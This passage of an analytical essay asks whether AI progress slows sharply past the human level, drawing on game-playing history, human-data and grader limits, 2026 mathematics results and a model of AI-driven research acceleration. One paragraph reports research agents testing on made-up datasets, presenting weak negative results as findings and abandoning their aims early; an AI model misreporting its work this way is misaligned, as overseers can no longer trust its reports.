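AlphaGo, from the AI company DeepMind, then passed the champions quickly. It beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in history, 4–1 in March 2016. Part of this leap came from more computing power. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* notes that one event in November 2014 used laptops with two processor cores, while AlphaGo used 1,202 processors against Fan Hui. Thompson and colleagues found that Go programs gained an average of 246 points per tenfold increase in computing power. At that rate, a 600-fold increase would add about 680 points without any improvement in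 software. That is probably an overestimate, because programs spread over many machines gain less from each one.

Go programs kept improving quickly after they passed the best human players. In May 2017 a newer AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player. In October DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which had learned only by playing against itself and beat the May version in 89 games out of 100, according to Grace (2020), *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*. That is a gain of about 360 rating points within months. Thompson and colleagues rate AlphaGo Zero at 5135, against 3800 for the human champion Shin Jinseo. The gap may be inflated, since much of it rests on games between programs, but AlphaGo Zero was clearly stronger. The version that beat Ke Jie also ran on a single machine, so the effort needed to play at champion level was falling rather than rising sharply just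 after AI had reached it. Today free programs such as KataGo play better than any professional on a good home computer.

Reaching champion level took far more computing power in Go than in chess. Thompson and colleagues roughly estimate that AlphaGo used about 7,500 times as much against Lee Sedol as Deep Blue had used against Kasparov. So the difficulty of matching the best human depends on how well human brains suit the game.

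### How long does AI take to cross the human range?

If the range of human intelligence is narrow, AI should pass from the level of the weakest people to that of the strongest almost at once. Yudkowsky thinks it is narrow because human brains are nearly identical. He would put a dull person and Einstein almost at the same point on a scale of intelligence, whereas people usually imagine them about as far apart as a mouse and a chimpanzee. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, an essay by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander on Slate Star Codex, explains that on this view an AI might take ten years to get from mouse to chimpanzee, then reach an ordinary person's level one day and Einstein's the next.

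AI Impacts checked how long AI had taken in practice to cross the range of human ability. Its pages *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) and *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) add a simpler board game and a fast-moving video game to chess and Go.

| Game | Beginner level | Level of the best players | Years to cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 |
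| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | about 2019 | about 21 |

None of these crossings was sudden. There is less evidence outside games. Programs that label photographs took only three years to get from an untrained person's score to a trained person's. Johnson reports in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* that programs detecting diabetic eye disease in photographs took about ten years just to get from slightly below the experts to slightly above them, but the dates on the same page, 1996 and 2016, are twenty years apart.

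### Broken rocket cars

Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, explains why the near-identity of human brains need not mean that AI will cross the human range quickly. She imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look the same, though some go at hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl. The slow cars have something broken, such as a fuel tank, and fixing one takes an afternoon because nearly all the work of designing a rocket car has already been done. Someone building a car from scratch still has to do that work, so getting it to crawl doesn't mean it will soon go as fast as the others.

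Human brains may differ in the same way. Every generation brings new harmful mutations, and natural selection removes them only gradually. Variation in human intelligence would then depend on how fast mutations arise, how much damage each does and how strongly selection acts against them. None of these has much to do with how hard it is to design a better brain. Grace adds that a dead person's brain also closely resembles a living person's, yet AI passed the level of a dead person long ago and did not quickly surpass living people.

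This reply to the argument from similar brains seems right to me. If people differ mainly in how many small things have gone wrong, the similarity of their brains shows how easy it would be to repair a brain, which is not what engineers are doing.

However, the crossing times are weaker evidence than they look, because the range from beginner to champion partly reflects training. Beginners play badly mainly because they lack practice, and might gain a thousand rating points with a few years of study. The gap between typical and exceptional people who have trained equally hard is surely much smaller than the gap between 800 and 2882. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* acknowledges that general intelligence may behave differently for this reason. Even so, programs on home computers were already better than an average player in 1984, with a rating of 1631, and took about 21 more years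 to pass the champions.

Yudkowsky's picture is a poor forecast of speed, at least for games, but it does not follow that difficulty rises sharply at the human level. Grace's evidence shows that the human range is wide, and the programs moved through it without getting stuck near the top. The wide range does weaken the argument from coincidence in one respect. If we count chess from 800 points up to about 3700, where draws may take over, human players cover about 70 per cent of the scale. If difficulty began to rise sharply at a random point on that scale, the point would probably fall among human players, though it would still be a coincidence if it fell right after the best of them.

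### Alexander's attempts to reconcile them

Alexander found Yudkowsky's argument convincing and Grace's data convincing too, and he tried out several ways to believe both.

He thought harmful mutations were only part of the answer. They explain why people differ, but a mouse still seems immeasurably further from an ordinary person than an ordinary person is from Einstein.

Human ability at chess may vary widely because chess is an unnatural task for a brain. Alexander imagines a child whose expensive gaming computer is locked to run only Minecraft, a game about building things out of blocks. When she needs a calculator, she builds one out of blocks, and it manages a few operations a second on a machine capable of billions. People who are bad at chess may be using their brains about as inefficiently, while masters use much more of the brain's capacity. But driving uses abilities that brains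 evolved for, such as seeing objects and steering around them, and self-driving cars still seemed to have stalled between the worst human drivers and the best when Alexander was writing.

Machines might also be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, and so fall within the human range overall. A self-driving car has split-second reflexes but may handle ice or an animal in the road badly. Alexander wonders why the average should land inside the human range so often. A reader of the essay offers a good answer, that we only hold contests where both sides have a chance, and so don't match people against computers at adding up a spreadsheet.

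Finally, human beings may be so far beyond other animals that even small differences among people are large compared with the gaps between other species. Suppose a mouse scores 10 for intelligence, a chimpanzee 20, a dull person 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. An AI that took five years to reach the chimpanzee's level could take almost fifty more to pass Einstein without slowing down. Alexander tried to check this with a measure that compares brain size with body size, on which mice score 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and people 7.5. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger as a ratio (five times against three), but the step from chimpanzee to person is larger as a difference (5 points against 2). He could not say which to use, and I don't think anyone can without a natural unit of intelligence.

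This last theory worries him, because if evolution got from apes to Einstein so quickly, intelligence must be easy to scale up once the basic design exists, just as a hydrogen bomb is hard to invent but easy to make bigger. That would be good evidence against a sharp rise in difficulty just past the human level, but he acknowledges that it doesn't match what engineers had found with chess programs and self-driving cars, where each improvement took a lot of work.

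### Tests with a top mark

Many other records of AI progress flatten near the human level. The usual example is ImageNet, a collection of photographs. A program gets five guesses at what each one shows. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) gives the best programs' error rates as 28.2 per cent in 2010, 15.3 per cent in 2012 and 4.5 per cent in 2015. A trained person got 5.1 per cent wrong. Progress slowed after 2015.

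On a test like this, gains in accuracy almost had to slow. The programs had cut their errors by almost 24 percentage points in five years, and only 4.5 points of error remained. If a program halves its errors every year, from 32 per cent to 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, its progress by that measure is steady, but its accuracy rises by 16 points in the first year and by 1 point in the last. A graph of its accuracy flattens near a careful person's score, because careful people also score near the top. Grace makes a related point about machine translation: one more percentage point of accuracy matters much more to users at 90 per cent than at 30.

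Errors in the answer key can also lower the maximum score. If 3 per cent of the official labels are wrong, a perfect program scores 97 per cent. The problem is worse on the eye-disease test, where the correct answer is usually the pooled opinion of several specialists, so a program would lose marks for noticing something they had all missed. Scores on such a test have to level off at about the human level, however easy it is to build a better program.

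Draughts also has a limit on how well it can be played. In 1994 the program Chinook drew six games with Marion Tinsley, widely considered the greatest player of all time, before he withdrew because of illness. In 2007 researchers proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. No program can do better than that from the starting position against a perfect opponent, though it could still get better at beating players who make mistakes. If results levelled off after 2007, that would not be evidence about how hard it is to make programs more intelligent.

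### From games to general ability

Chess and Go are evidence against some explanations of why AI might stall at the human level, such as the idea that people cannot build anything more capable than themselves. The programmers of Deep Blue and AlphaGo would have lost badly to the champions their programs beat. So people can build a program that is better than they are, and better than the best person alive, at least at a single skill.

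It is harder to infer much about general ability from games. A game has exact rules and a clear winner, and a program can play millions of games against itself overnight. A program that does scientific research cannot check its ideas as easily, and one that learns mainly from human writing may face a limit that AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games, did not. AI Impacts warns that most of its cases, and the ones it knows best, are board games.

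*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* shares Kelly's doubt that minds can be ranked on a single scale. Even Stockfish is not better than people at every part of chess. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes drawn positions that the engine rates as winning because it has extra pieces. This weakness has almost no effect on its results against human opponents, who rarely get the chance to exploit it. In work that needs every skill at once, a similar gap could hold a machine back for a long time.

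Chess and Go are also only two cases. If progress got sharply harder just past the level of the best people in one skill out of five, two skills picked at random would both be free of the problem 64 per cent of the time. The smooth progress in chess and Go is therefore strong evidence only against an obstacle that would affect nearly every skill.

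## Does AI that learns from people stall at their level?

Chess and Go programs passed the champions without much trouble, but an obstacle that affected nearly every skill could still hold machines at the human level. Learning from people might be such an obstacle. AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing against itself, whereas the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude begin with text that people wrote. People also design these models and grade many of their answers. If models cannot surpass the people they learn from, progress will get sharply harder just past the human level because that is the level of their teachers. The human level here means the ability of the best experts, because their work is part of what the models learn from.

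### Learning from text

Engineers first train a language model to predict text. As the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, they give it a passage with the last word missing and adjust it to give the missing word a higher probability. They repeat this over a large share of everything people have written.

The argument for a ceiling follows from that procedure. A perfect predictor would continue any passage as its author would have. Given the start of a proof, it would go on as a mathematician would, mistakes included, and if no mathematician knew how to finish, it would produce the kind of failed attempt that mathematicians produce. Extra computing power brings the model closer to perfect prediction, but a model that only imitates people can become no more able than they are.

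A more careful version appears in Noahpinion's *The end of the age of heroes* (2026), a post on the economist Noah Smith's blog. On this view, AI does well when the solution comes from reading the entire literature and combining existing insights, but it is still worse than people at truly new leaps. Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind puts it as "LLMs can't jump" (an LLM is a large language model). This is probably the best current case for a ceiling that comes from human data. But nobody has read the entire literature, so a machine that only recombined other people's ideas could still solve problems that defeat every living expert. Its limit would be what humanity's existing ideas imply, which may be far above the ability of any one person.

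In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". This is more a criticism of the concept than a claim about how sharply building intelligence gets harder. They describe a world with AI far more advanced than that of 2025, and add that they are not claiming progress will stop there.

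A model trained only to imitate people can outperform them. Suppose that 101 doctors have to choose between two diagnoses, and that each is right 60 per cent of the time, independently of the others. A model that learns to give the doctors' most common answer will be right about 98 per cent of the time. This only removes mistakes that differ from doctor to doctor, so the model will still repeat any false belief that the whole profession shares.

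Predicting a text can also take more ability than writing it, as Yudkowsky pointed out about language models in 2023. Suppose an author multiplies two large prime numbers and prints the product followed by the primes. The author only had to multiply, but a model predicting the primes from the product has to factor a large number, which is far harder. Similarly, a chemist can read a new compound's melting point off a thermometer, but predicting it takes a good theory of the compound. A perfect predictor would therefore need abilities that no author has, so the training task itself does not limit a model to the human level.

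In practice this may not help much. Such passages are a small part of all text, and a model that guesses badly at them loses very little of its score, so training only weakly favours the harder skill. A model might also have the skill but not show it, because the most likely continuation of a question is the answer a person would give. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) found signs of this tendency in a test on quantum field theory. The stronger models usually applied the right physics, but they sometimes gave a familiar textbook result instead of the one the question asked for. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 98.7 per cent, so this tendency cannot have lowered its score by much.

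### Rewards in place of teachers

Reinforcement learning, or training by reward, doesn't need a teacher who is better than the model. The model attempts a problem many times, a program marks each attempt, and engineers adjust the model to make it more likely to repeat what led to right answers. Nobody has to know how to solve the problem, as long as something can recognise a solution. The standard example is AlphaGo Zero, which played Go far better than any human after three days of training. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) uses it to argue that there is no ceiling at the human level.

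The method fails when the model never succeeds. If one attempt in 1,000 works, 10,000 attempts supply about ten successes to learn from. If one in 10 million works, 10,000 attempts will almost certainly supply none. Human text is still useful because it brings the model to the point where some attempts succeed, and engineers can then set harder problems as it improves. How far the model can improve depends on what a program can check.

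If AI that only imitates people stalls, training by reward can take it further, after a limited effort to invent the method and make it work for language models. AI companies have largely done this for mathematics and programming. They may need a similar effort for each kind of work that still lacks a reliable way to check results.

After the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, Yudkowsky wrote that the methods behind the proof should generalise to making AI "very good at anything you can definitely test" (quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

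### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics suits training by reward unusually well because a computer can check every step of a proof written in Lean, a language made for this purpose, however strange the proof is. If something other than a shortage of reliable feedback held AI at the level of the best experts, it should have shown up in mathematics.

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, recalls in *A beginning for mathematics* (2026) that AI systems could not reliably add two numbers three years earlier, and that in 2025 they reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In January 2026 he still put their ability at "about the level of a contest problem", Alberto reports in *The Month AI Conquered Math*. In May an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how often the same distance can occur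 among points in a plane. That summer Timothy Gowers, who holds a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, said that GPT-5.6 Pro had twice solved, on its first attempt, a problem he had already spent considerable time on, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*.

OpenAI's agents then solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, which he had found with the company's model Claude. In about sixteen months, AI had gone from the level of the best school students to a proof that no mathematician had found in 167 years. It passed the level of professional mathematicians somewhere in between, without pausing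 there.

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) reports that AI, or people with heavy help from it, had solved dozens of open problems within a few months, and calls AI systems "superhuman" at finding solutions to such problems.

A count of solved problems leaves out the effort they took, so it can't show how difficulty rises. OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026, described in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems*, gives some figures for effort. The company posed about 4,000 problems to its agents, and they solved at least 372, or 9 per cent. On average, a solution took as much computing power as three hours of reasoning with the models that OpenAI sells. This is very little for a problem that people had failed to solve for decades. But OpenAI did not say which problems its agents had failed to solve, and without that list nobody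 can tell whether the other 91 per cent are slightly harder or lie past a point where difficulty rises sharply.

Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) adds that the solutions include 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, or 18 per cent. The agents seem to have done better on these 500 than on the rest, which suggests that fame is not a good guide to difficulty, though famous problems also have a larger literature to draw on.

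Ordinary tests are no longer much use at this level. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports a score of 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and describes this as the most the test can measure.

Zahavy's defenders can answer these results by pointing to Alpöge's own account. Claude began to get ahead of Alpöge only after he had guided it towards combining two quite different ideas from a simpler setting, one of which was already new. Perhaps he supplied the conceptual leap and Claude the enormous calculation that followed. This defence is harder to apply to the OpenAI release, where most of the solutions came from a single prompt with no further guidance. AI also did more than find counterexamples, which a patient search might turn up. The Riemann hypothesis needed a proof, and so did a weaker version of it that *New Math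 from OpenAI* treats as the release's headline result.

Nobody has defined a leap precisely enough to tell whether a finished proof contains one. Recombination may be all that AI does, but if so, recombination can prove the Riemann hypothesis, and the wall for proving theorems is far above the human level. Litt, who had just conceded a large bet about what AI could do in mathematics, wrote in August that the models still could not do "certain kinds of high quality research", but that he expected this to change soon.

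### When people do the marking

Much of what people want from AI, such as essays and advice, can't be graded by a program. For these tasks, engineers show human raters pairs of answers and train the model towards the ones the raters prefer. Often they first train a second model to predict the raters' choices, but that model learns from the same raters. This method works as long as the raters can tell which answer is better.

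Suppose people pick the better of two answers with probability *p*. Engineers need about 1/(*p* − ½)² comparisons to be fairly sure that the preference is real, meaning that the result is two standard errors from the 50% expected by chance.

| How often raters pick the better answer | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 75% | 16 |
| 60% | 100 |
| 55% | 400 |
| 51% | 10,000 |
| 50% | no number is enough |

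When the model is weak, the raters are in the top row because they easily see what is wrong with its answers. As the model catches up with them, *p* falls towards a half and each further lesson needs more comparisons. Learning from human grading therefore gets harder and harder until it stops. If raters prefer a confident mistake to an unfamiliar truth, *p* falls below a half and the training makes the model worse.

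This wall need not be exactly at the human level, because people can often recognise a good answer that they could not have found. For example, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, collected 50 unpublished problems from physicists, each with a definite answer. A world expert without AI would typically need about a day or less to solve one. GPT-6 Astra, working alone with web search and a computer, answered 49 of them correctly, at an average cost of under $3.

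Astra's first score was lower because the researchers had marked several more of its answers wrong. When they consulted the experts who had set the problems, the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions, and each time the corrected solution agreed with Astra's. If those first marks had been used as rewards, they would have trained the model to repeat the experts' mistakes. But the experts found the errors once a different answer led them to look again, so they could check solutions at a higher level than they had solved the problems.

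The same thing has happened on a larger scale. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, asked physicists to recheck six well-known tests on which the best models had seemed to do badly. One grading program had rejected a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the answer key gave the same quantity as √6P/18. On the three tests that drew on published exercises, the physicists examined 152 answers marked wrong and found the model at fault in four. On CritPt, a test of research-level problems, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 32 to 87.5 per cent.

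The corrected scores may be slightly generous. On four of the tests, the reviewers checked only questions that the model had failed every time, so they would have missed any wrong answer that matched a wrong key. They also threw out questions they could not defend, including 86 of the 202 in one test. Still, faults in the marking mostly explain why the original scores seemed to show AI stalling below the experts.

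Checking a solution is not always easier than finding one. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* reports that Alpöge's attempt to write out his proof for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". At five minutes a page, one person would need about ten years of full-time work to read it. But he had also released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, which computers could check in hours. The day after the release, the organisations that maintain Lean and its library of proofs declared their "full confidence" in it, according to a statement quoted in Jesse Singal's *The Strange, Dark Tale* (2026).

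In mathematics, machines can check solutions, which avoids the limits of human graders. Those limits remain where there is no machine check. Only 127 of OpenAI's 372 solutions came with code that a machine could check, and the three manuscripts withdrawn soon after the release were all among those without it.

### Martian builders

People might also hold AI back as its designers. If Martians far cleverer than people also built AI, their progress might slow as their machines approached the Martian level, while ours slowed as our machines approached the human level. Each level would matter only to the engineers who happened to be at it, but human engineers would still find the difficulty rising sharply where Yudkowsky sees no reason for it to.

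On this view, the effort a step takes depends on how far it is above the builders' own level. For example, each step might take 10 units of effort up to that level, 100 for the first level above it, 1,000 for the second and 10,000 for the third. People working alone would then need 11,100 units to get three levels past themselves. But if each new machine joins the builders and lifts them to its own level, every step is only one level above whoever is building, and the three steps take 300 units in total. Each step past the human level still takes ten times as much effort as the steps below it, but the effort no longer grows from one step to the next. Progress would stop at the human level only if builders could never make anything better than themselves, and the programmers of Deep Blue and AlphaGo had already done so at a single skill.

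The argument also assumes that builders put their own ability into the machine. Engineers who train a language model mostly don't do this; they choose the data, the training procedure and the rewards, and the model develops its skills during training. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist has the expertise to attempt more than a fraction of their 50 problems, so whoever built Astra surely could not have solved most of them.

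A defender of the Martian argument might reply that the real builders are all the people whose writing and problems went into the training. This is fair, but it turns the argument into a restatement of the ceiling from text, and the same answers apply. The people developing the model still have to judge whether it is better than the last one, because the data cannot do that for them. If no program can decide this, their case belongs in the lower rows of the table.

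### Running out of data

Even with perfect engineers and graders, an AI could run short of information about the world. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) uses this point to argue against Bostrom's account of an intelligence explosion. Bostrom takes the rate at which a system becomes more intelligent to be the effort spent on improving it divided by its recalcitrance, or resistance to improvement. Benthall examines the recalcitrance of prediction, an ability that any intelligent system needs.

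He models prediction with Bayes' rule, P(H|D) = P(D|H) × P(H) / P(D). The probability of a hypothesis H after seeing the data D is the probability of those data if H is true, times the probability of H beforehand, divided by the overall probability of the data. To predict better, an agent can try to improve four things.

- It can calculate the formula more accurately, but never better than perfectly.
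- It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
- It could start from better beliefs, the P(H) in the formula. Benthall thinks it has no intelligent way to do this, because whatever it learns from experience already counts as data.
- It can gather better data. This has no upper bound, but the agent has to go out and interact with the world, so the difficulty depends on its surroundings and not only on its intelligence.

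He concludes that a system which only rewrites its own code will soon run out of improvements.

For example, it takes about 10,000 tosses to tell whether a coin lands heads 50 or 51 per cent of the time, by the same arithmetic as for the raters. Even a superintelligence cannot tell from only 100 tosses.

Benthall's argument sets limits for an ideal reasoner and does not mention people, who may be far below those limits because they calculate slowly and badly and have seen little of the available data. He writes that recalcitrance is infinite at the limit, but this leaves open how it behaves before then. The starting beliefs of real systems are not fixed either, since a language model begins each new task with beliefs formed by its training data. He grants that the argument is not decisive, and it covers only systems that improve themselves without new hardware or data, both of which AI companies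 keep buying.

The data limit would fall at the human level if scientists had already learned nearly everything they could from the existing data. This was clearly false in mathematics, where the Riemann hypothesis followed all along from axioms that everyone had. The assumption is more plausible in the experimental sciences. Donovan (2025), in *What Happens When 'Superintelligence' Doesn't Appear in a Few Months?*, objects that a superintelligence would still need new observations wherever the present ones conflict. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* (2026) likewise predicts that fields will be harder for AI the further they are from pure deduction, since only experiments can decide between theories that are equally possible on paper.

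A cleverer investigator needs fewer experiments, though. If one of 1,024 samples is contaminated, testing them one by one takes about 512 tests on average. Mixing drops from half of the samples, testing the mixture, and repeating this with whichever half contains the contaminated sample takes ten. Each test gives a yes or no in both cases, but the second method chooses tests that reveal more. Data limits therefore suggest that progress gets harder in sciences where experiments are slow or expensive. They stop progress only for a system that cannot run any experiments or already chooses the best possible ones.

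### Work that is hard to mark

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. We should expect such a gap if human grading is the obstacle, because models would keep improving on tasks a program can grade and level off near the human level on the rest.

The main measurement behind their claim comes from a paper all three co-wrote, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The team took the central questions of two unpublished AI papers and gave each to an agent. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and further computing power for experiments. The original papers' authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the graders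 rejected both of the agents' papers outright, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

Some of the agents' failures are hard to explain by a lack of good teachers. The agents tested promising ideas on small or made-up datasets and reported the weak negative results as findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their $3,000 budget unspent. They had other AI tools review their drafts. Those tools never recommended acceptance and spotted many of the faults that the human reviewers later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Since they had usable criticism, at least on these points, their failure to act on it seems to reflect a skill they have not yet learned more than a ceiling set by the graders.

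These results are not evidence of a stall either. A stall at the human level would be a run of successive models that all scored about as well as good researchers. These papers were well below that standard, and the tests covered two research questions and models of roughly one generation. A repeat of one test with GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results, but stronger models have since come out. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests regularly, but in November 2026 they were still citing the first results, and showing that a gap is growing takes at least two measurements of open-ended work. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way, though Kirgis and colleagues think the papers were too poor for this to have mattered.

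Trends of this kind are hard to measure because scores are so noisy. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, sent the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and Kirgis and colleagues report that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second run. Their own method avoids careless reviewing, but it takes days of an expert's time for each paper, so there were only two papers. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) found that almost every other published test of long, realistic tasks lacked something essential, such as a clear statement of what it measured or a record of how often people had stepped in to help. For most open-ended work, there is no series of comparable scores in which a plateau could appear.

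Physics offers some informal evidence. Despite Astra's 49 correct answers, agents had not produced a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics by October 2026. Chandra and colleagues suggest this is because calculation comes late in research, after someone has found a question worth asking. In their experience, agents are poor at swapping a problem that is too hard for a related one that is simpler and just as interesting. When asked to invent problems, agents dwell on details that physicists find dull. The researchers say they cannot quantify any of this.

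A ceiling set by human graders is most plausible for skills like choosing good problems, because it can take a very long time to find out whether a choice was good. Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Grant Sanderson* (2026), with the maker of a popular series of mathematics videos, discusses how verifying a conceptual breakthrough can take a century. Engineers cannot wait that long to reward a model, so they would have to rely on the opinions of current experts. A model trained this way would improve quickly until its taste was about as good as theirs. If its judgement then surpassed theirs, the experts would have trouble telling its better judgements from its mistakes, and so would anyone trying to measure whether it had stalled.

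## If there is no sharp upturn, does progress speed up?

If AI passes the best experts and the difficulty curve has no sharp upturn there, progress could either slow down or keep accelerating. Every improvement makes AI a better researcher, but it also uses up one of the easier ideas, so the next improvement takes more work. Whether progress speeds up depends on which effect is stronger.

### A model of AI that does its own research

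Let ability *I* be the amount of AI research that AI does in a year, with *I* = 1 when it matches all the human experts in the field combined. The human level here means the level of the best experts, and only in AI research. Reaching ability *I* takes a total effort of *R* = *I*^*m*, where *R* is measured in units of the effort it took to reach the human level and *m* sets how steeply difficulty rises. At the human level, people hand the research over to AI, so from then on the effort per year is proportional to *I*.

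With *m* = 2, reaching abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 8 takes 1, 4, 16 and 64 units of effort in total, so the three doublings take 3, 12 and 48 units. Each doubling takes four times as much effort as the one before, or 2^*m* times as much in general. But the AI doing the work is twice as productive as it was one doubling earlier, so each doubling takes 2^*m* / 2 = 2^(*m* − 1) times as long as the last. This is 0.71 times as long for *m* = 0.5, the same time for *m* = 1, and twice as long for *m* = 2.

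To convert ratios to years, the table also assumes that human-level AI would need ten years to redo all the research that led up to it. This gives the growth equation d*I*/d*t* = *I*^(2 − *m*) / (10*m*).

| Rise in ability | Years if *m* = 0.5 | Years if *m* = 1 | Years if *m* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 2.9 | 6.9 | 20 |
| 2 to 4 | 2.1 | 6.9 | 40 |
| 4 to 8 | 1.5 | 6.9 | 80 |
| 8 to 16 | 1.0 | 6.9 | 160 |

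The curve for *m* = 2 has no bend, yet each doubling takes longer than the last. Progress is still faster if AI does the research. AI needs 20 years for the first doubling and 40 for the second, while people working alone at their old pace would need 30 and 120. But progress does not keep speeding up, because ability rises by the same amount every year, which is a shrinking share of what AI can already do.

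The returns to research, *r*, are 1/*m*, so each doubling takes less time than the last when *r* is above 1. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* also notes that how fast growth looks depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. This threshold depends on the scale too. The model avoids the problem by measuring intelligence by the research done per year, so an AI that scores twice as high on some test but does only 10 per cent more research counts as 10 per cent more intelligent.

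The table's ten years is an invented figure, and the result depends heavily on it. The essay *Why AI may not foom* in effect uses 80 years, because it supposes that AI research began in 2000 and that one AI matches the world's researchers in 2080. With *m* = 1, the AI's ability would then take more than fifty years to double, which is exponential growth but too slow to call an explosion. Counting calendar years exaggerates the delay, though, because most research is recent. If research effort had been doubling every two years, all the work ever done would amount to less than three years' work at the latest pace, and AI would double its ability every two years.

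With *m* = 0.5, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into ten years, and ability becomes infinite at the end of that period. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains that growth can do this only if it compounds infinitely many times within a finite period. This cannot happen if each generation of AI takes a fixed time to build, however large the gains. With one new generation a year and *m* = 0.5, ability would be about 38 after ten years and about 390 after twelve. That growth is still enormous, so the argument for an intelligence explosion is nearly as strong without infinite ability.

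### What each kind of upturn does

Now suppose *m* is 0.8 up to the human level, so that each doubling would take 0.87 times as long as the one before if nothing changed. The table adds an upturn exactly at the human level.

| Difficulty past the human level | Years for each of the next four doublings |
|---|---|
| No upturn | 5.2, 4.5, 3.9, 3.4 |
| Lump of 3 units | a wait of 30 years, then 5.2, 4.5, 3.9, 3.4 |
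| Every step takes ten times the effort, *m* still 0.8 | 52, 45, 39, 34 |
| *m* jumps to 3 | 45, 180, 720, 2,880 |
| Wall | no further doublings |

A lump only delays progress, and the length of the delay depends on who is doing the research. An AI with a thousand times the research output of the human field would clear the same 3 units in 11 days. Once people have handed over the research, a lump causes the longest delay if it comes at the human level.

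A steeper slope could mean that every step takes ten times the effort while *m* stays the same. The doublings would then start out ten times as long but still shrink. It could also mean that *m* jumps to 3, in which case each doubling takes four times as long as the last and progress soon practically stops. The first doubling takes about half a century either way, so an observer would have to wait for the second to distinguish the two cases.

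### Bottleneck or breakthrough

Yudkowsky gets from a smooth curve to an explosion by "folding in" the curve. Natural selection acted on brains from outside at a roughly steady rate, and he thinks intelligence rose in proportion to the accumulated selection, or somewhat faster. He then keeps the difficulty of each improvement the same but lets the mind's current ability determine how fast it improves. In the model, his reading of evolution corresponds to an *m* of 1 or slightly less, so each doubling takes the same time as the one before, or less.

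He predicts a "bottleneck or breakthrough" split. A self-improving mind without outside help either gets stuck, as he thought every AI of 2013 did, or takes off, and only a narrow band of minds makes slow, steady progress. One smooth curve can produce both outcomes. With *m* = 0.5, an AI at a ten-thousandth of the human level would need 290 years to double its ability, while one at a hundred times the human level would need three and a half months. Anyone watching the weak AI would conclude that self-improvement doesn't work. With *m* = 1 the split disappears, because every mind takes 6.9 years to double its ability. With *m* = 2 it reverses, and weak minds double their ability faster than able ones.

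The prediction therefore depends on *m* being clearly below 1, and the fossil evidence is too rough to establish that. If ability rose fourfold between *Australopithecus* and modern humans, an *m* of 1.5 would mean that the gain from each unit of selection halved over that period, and the fossils cannot rule out a decline of that size.

Yudkowsky is also unsure where the breakthrough would begin. Good started his chain from a machine that far surpasses every person in every intellectual activity, which Yudkowsky thinks is far more than necessary. His upper limit is an AI equivalent of von Neumann that thinks faster than people and along more lines at once. He reasons that if such an AI could not build anything better than itself, neither could people. His middle guess is well below that level, but far above a program that only tidies up other programs. He allows, though, that mice would probably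 do no better than chance at modifying mice. If the same is true of weak AI, people have to raise AI to the level of a competent computer scientist before it can contribute much.

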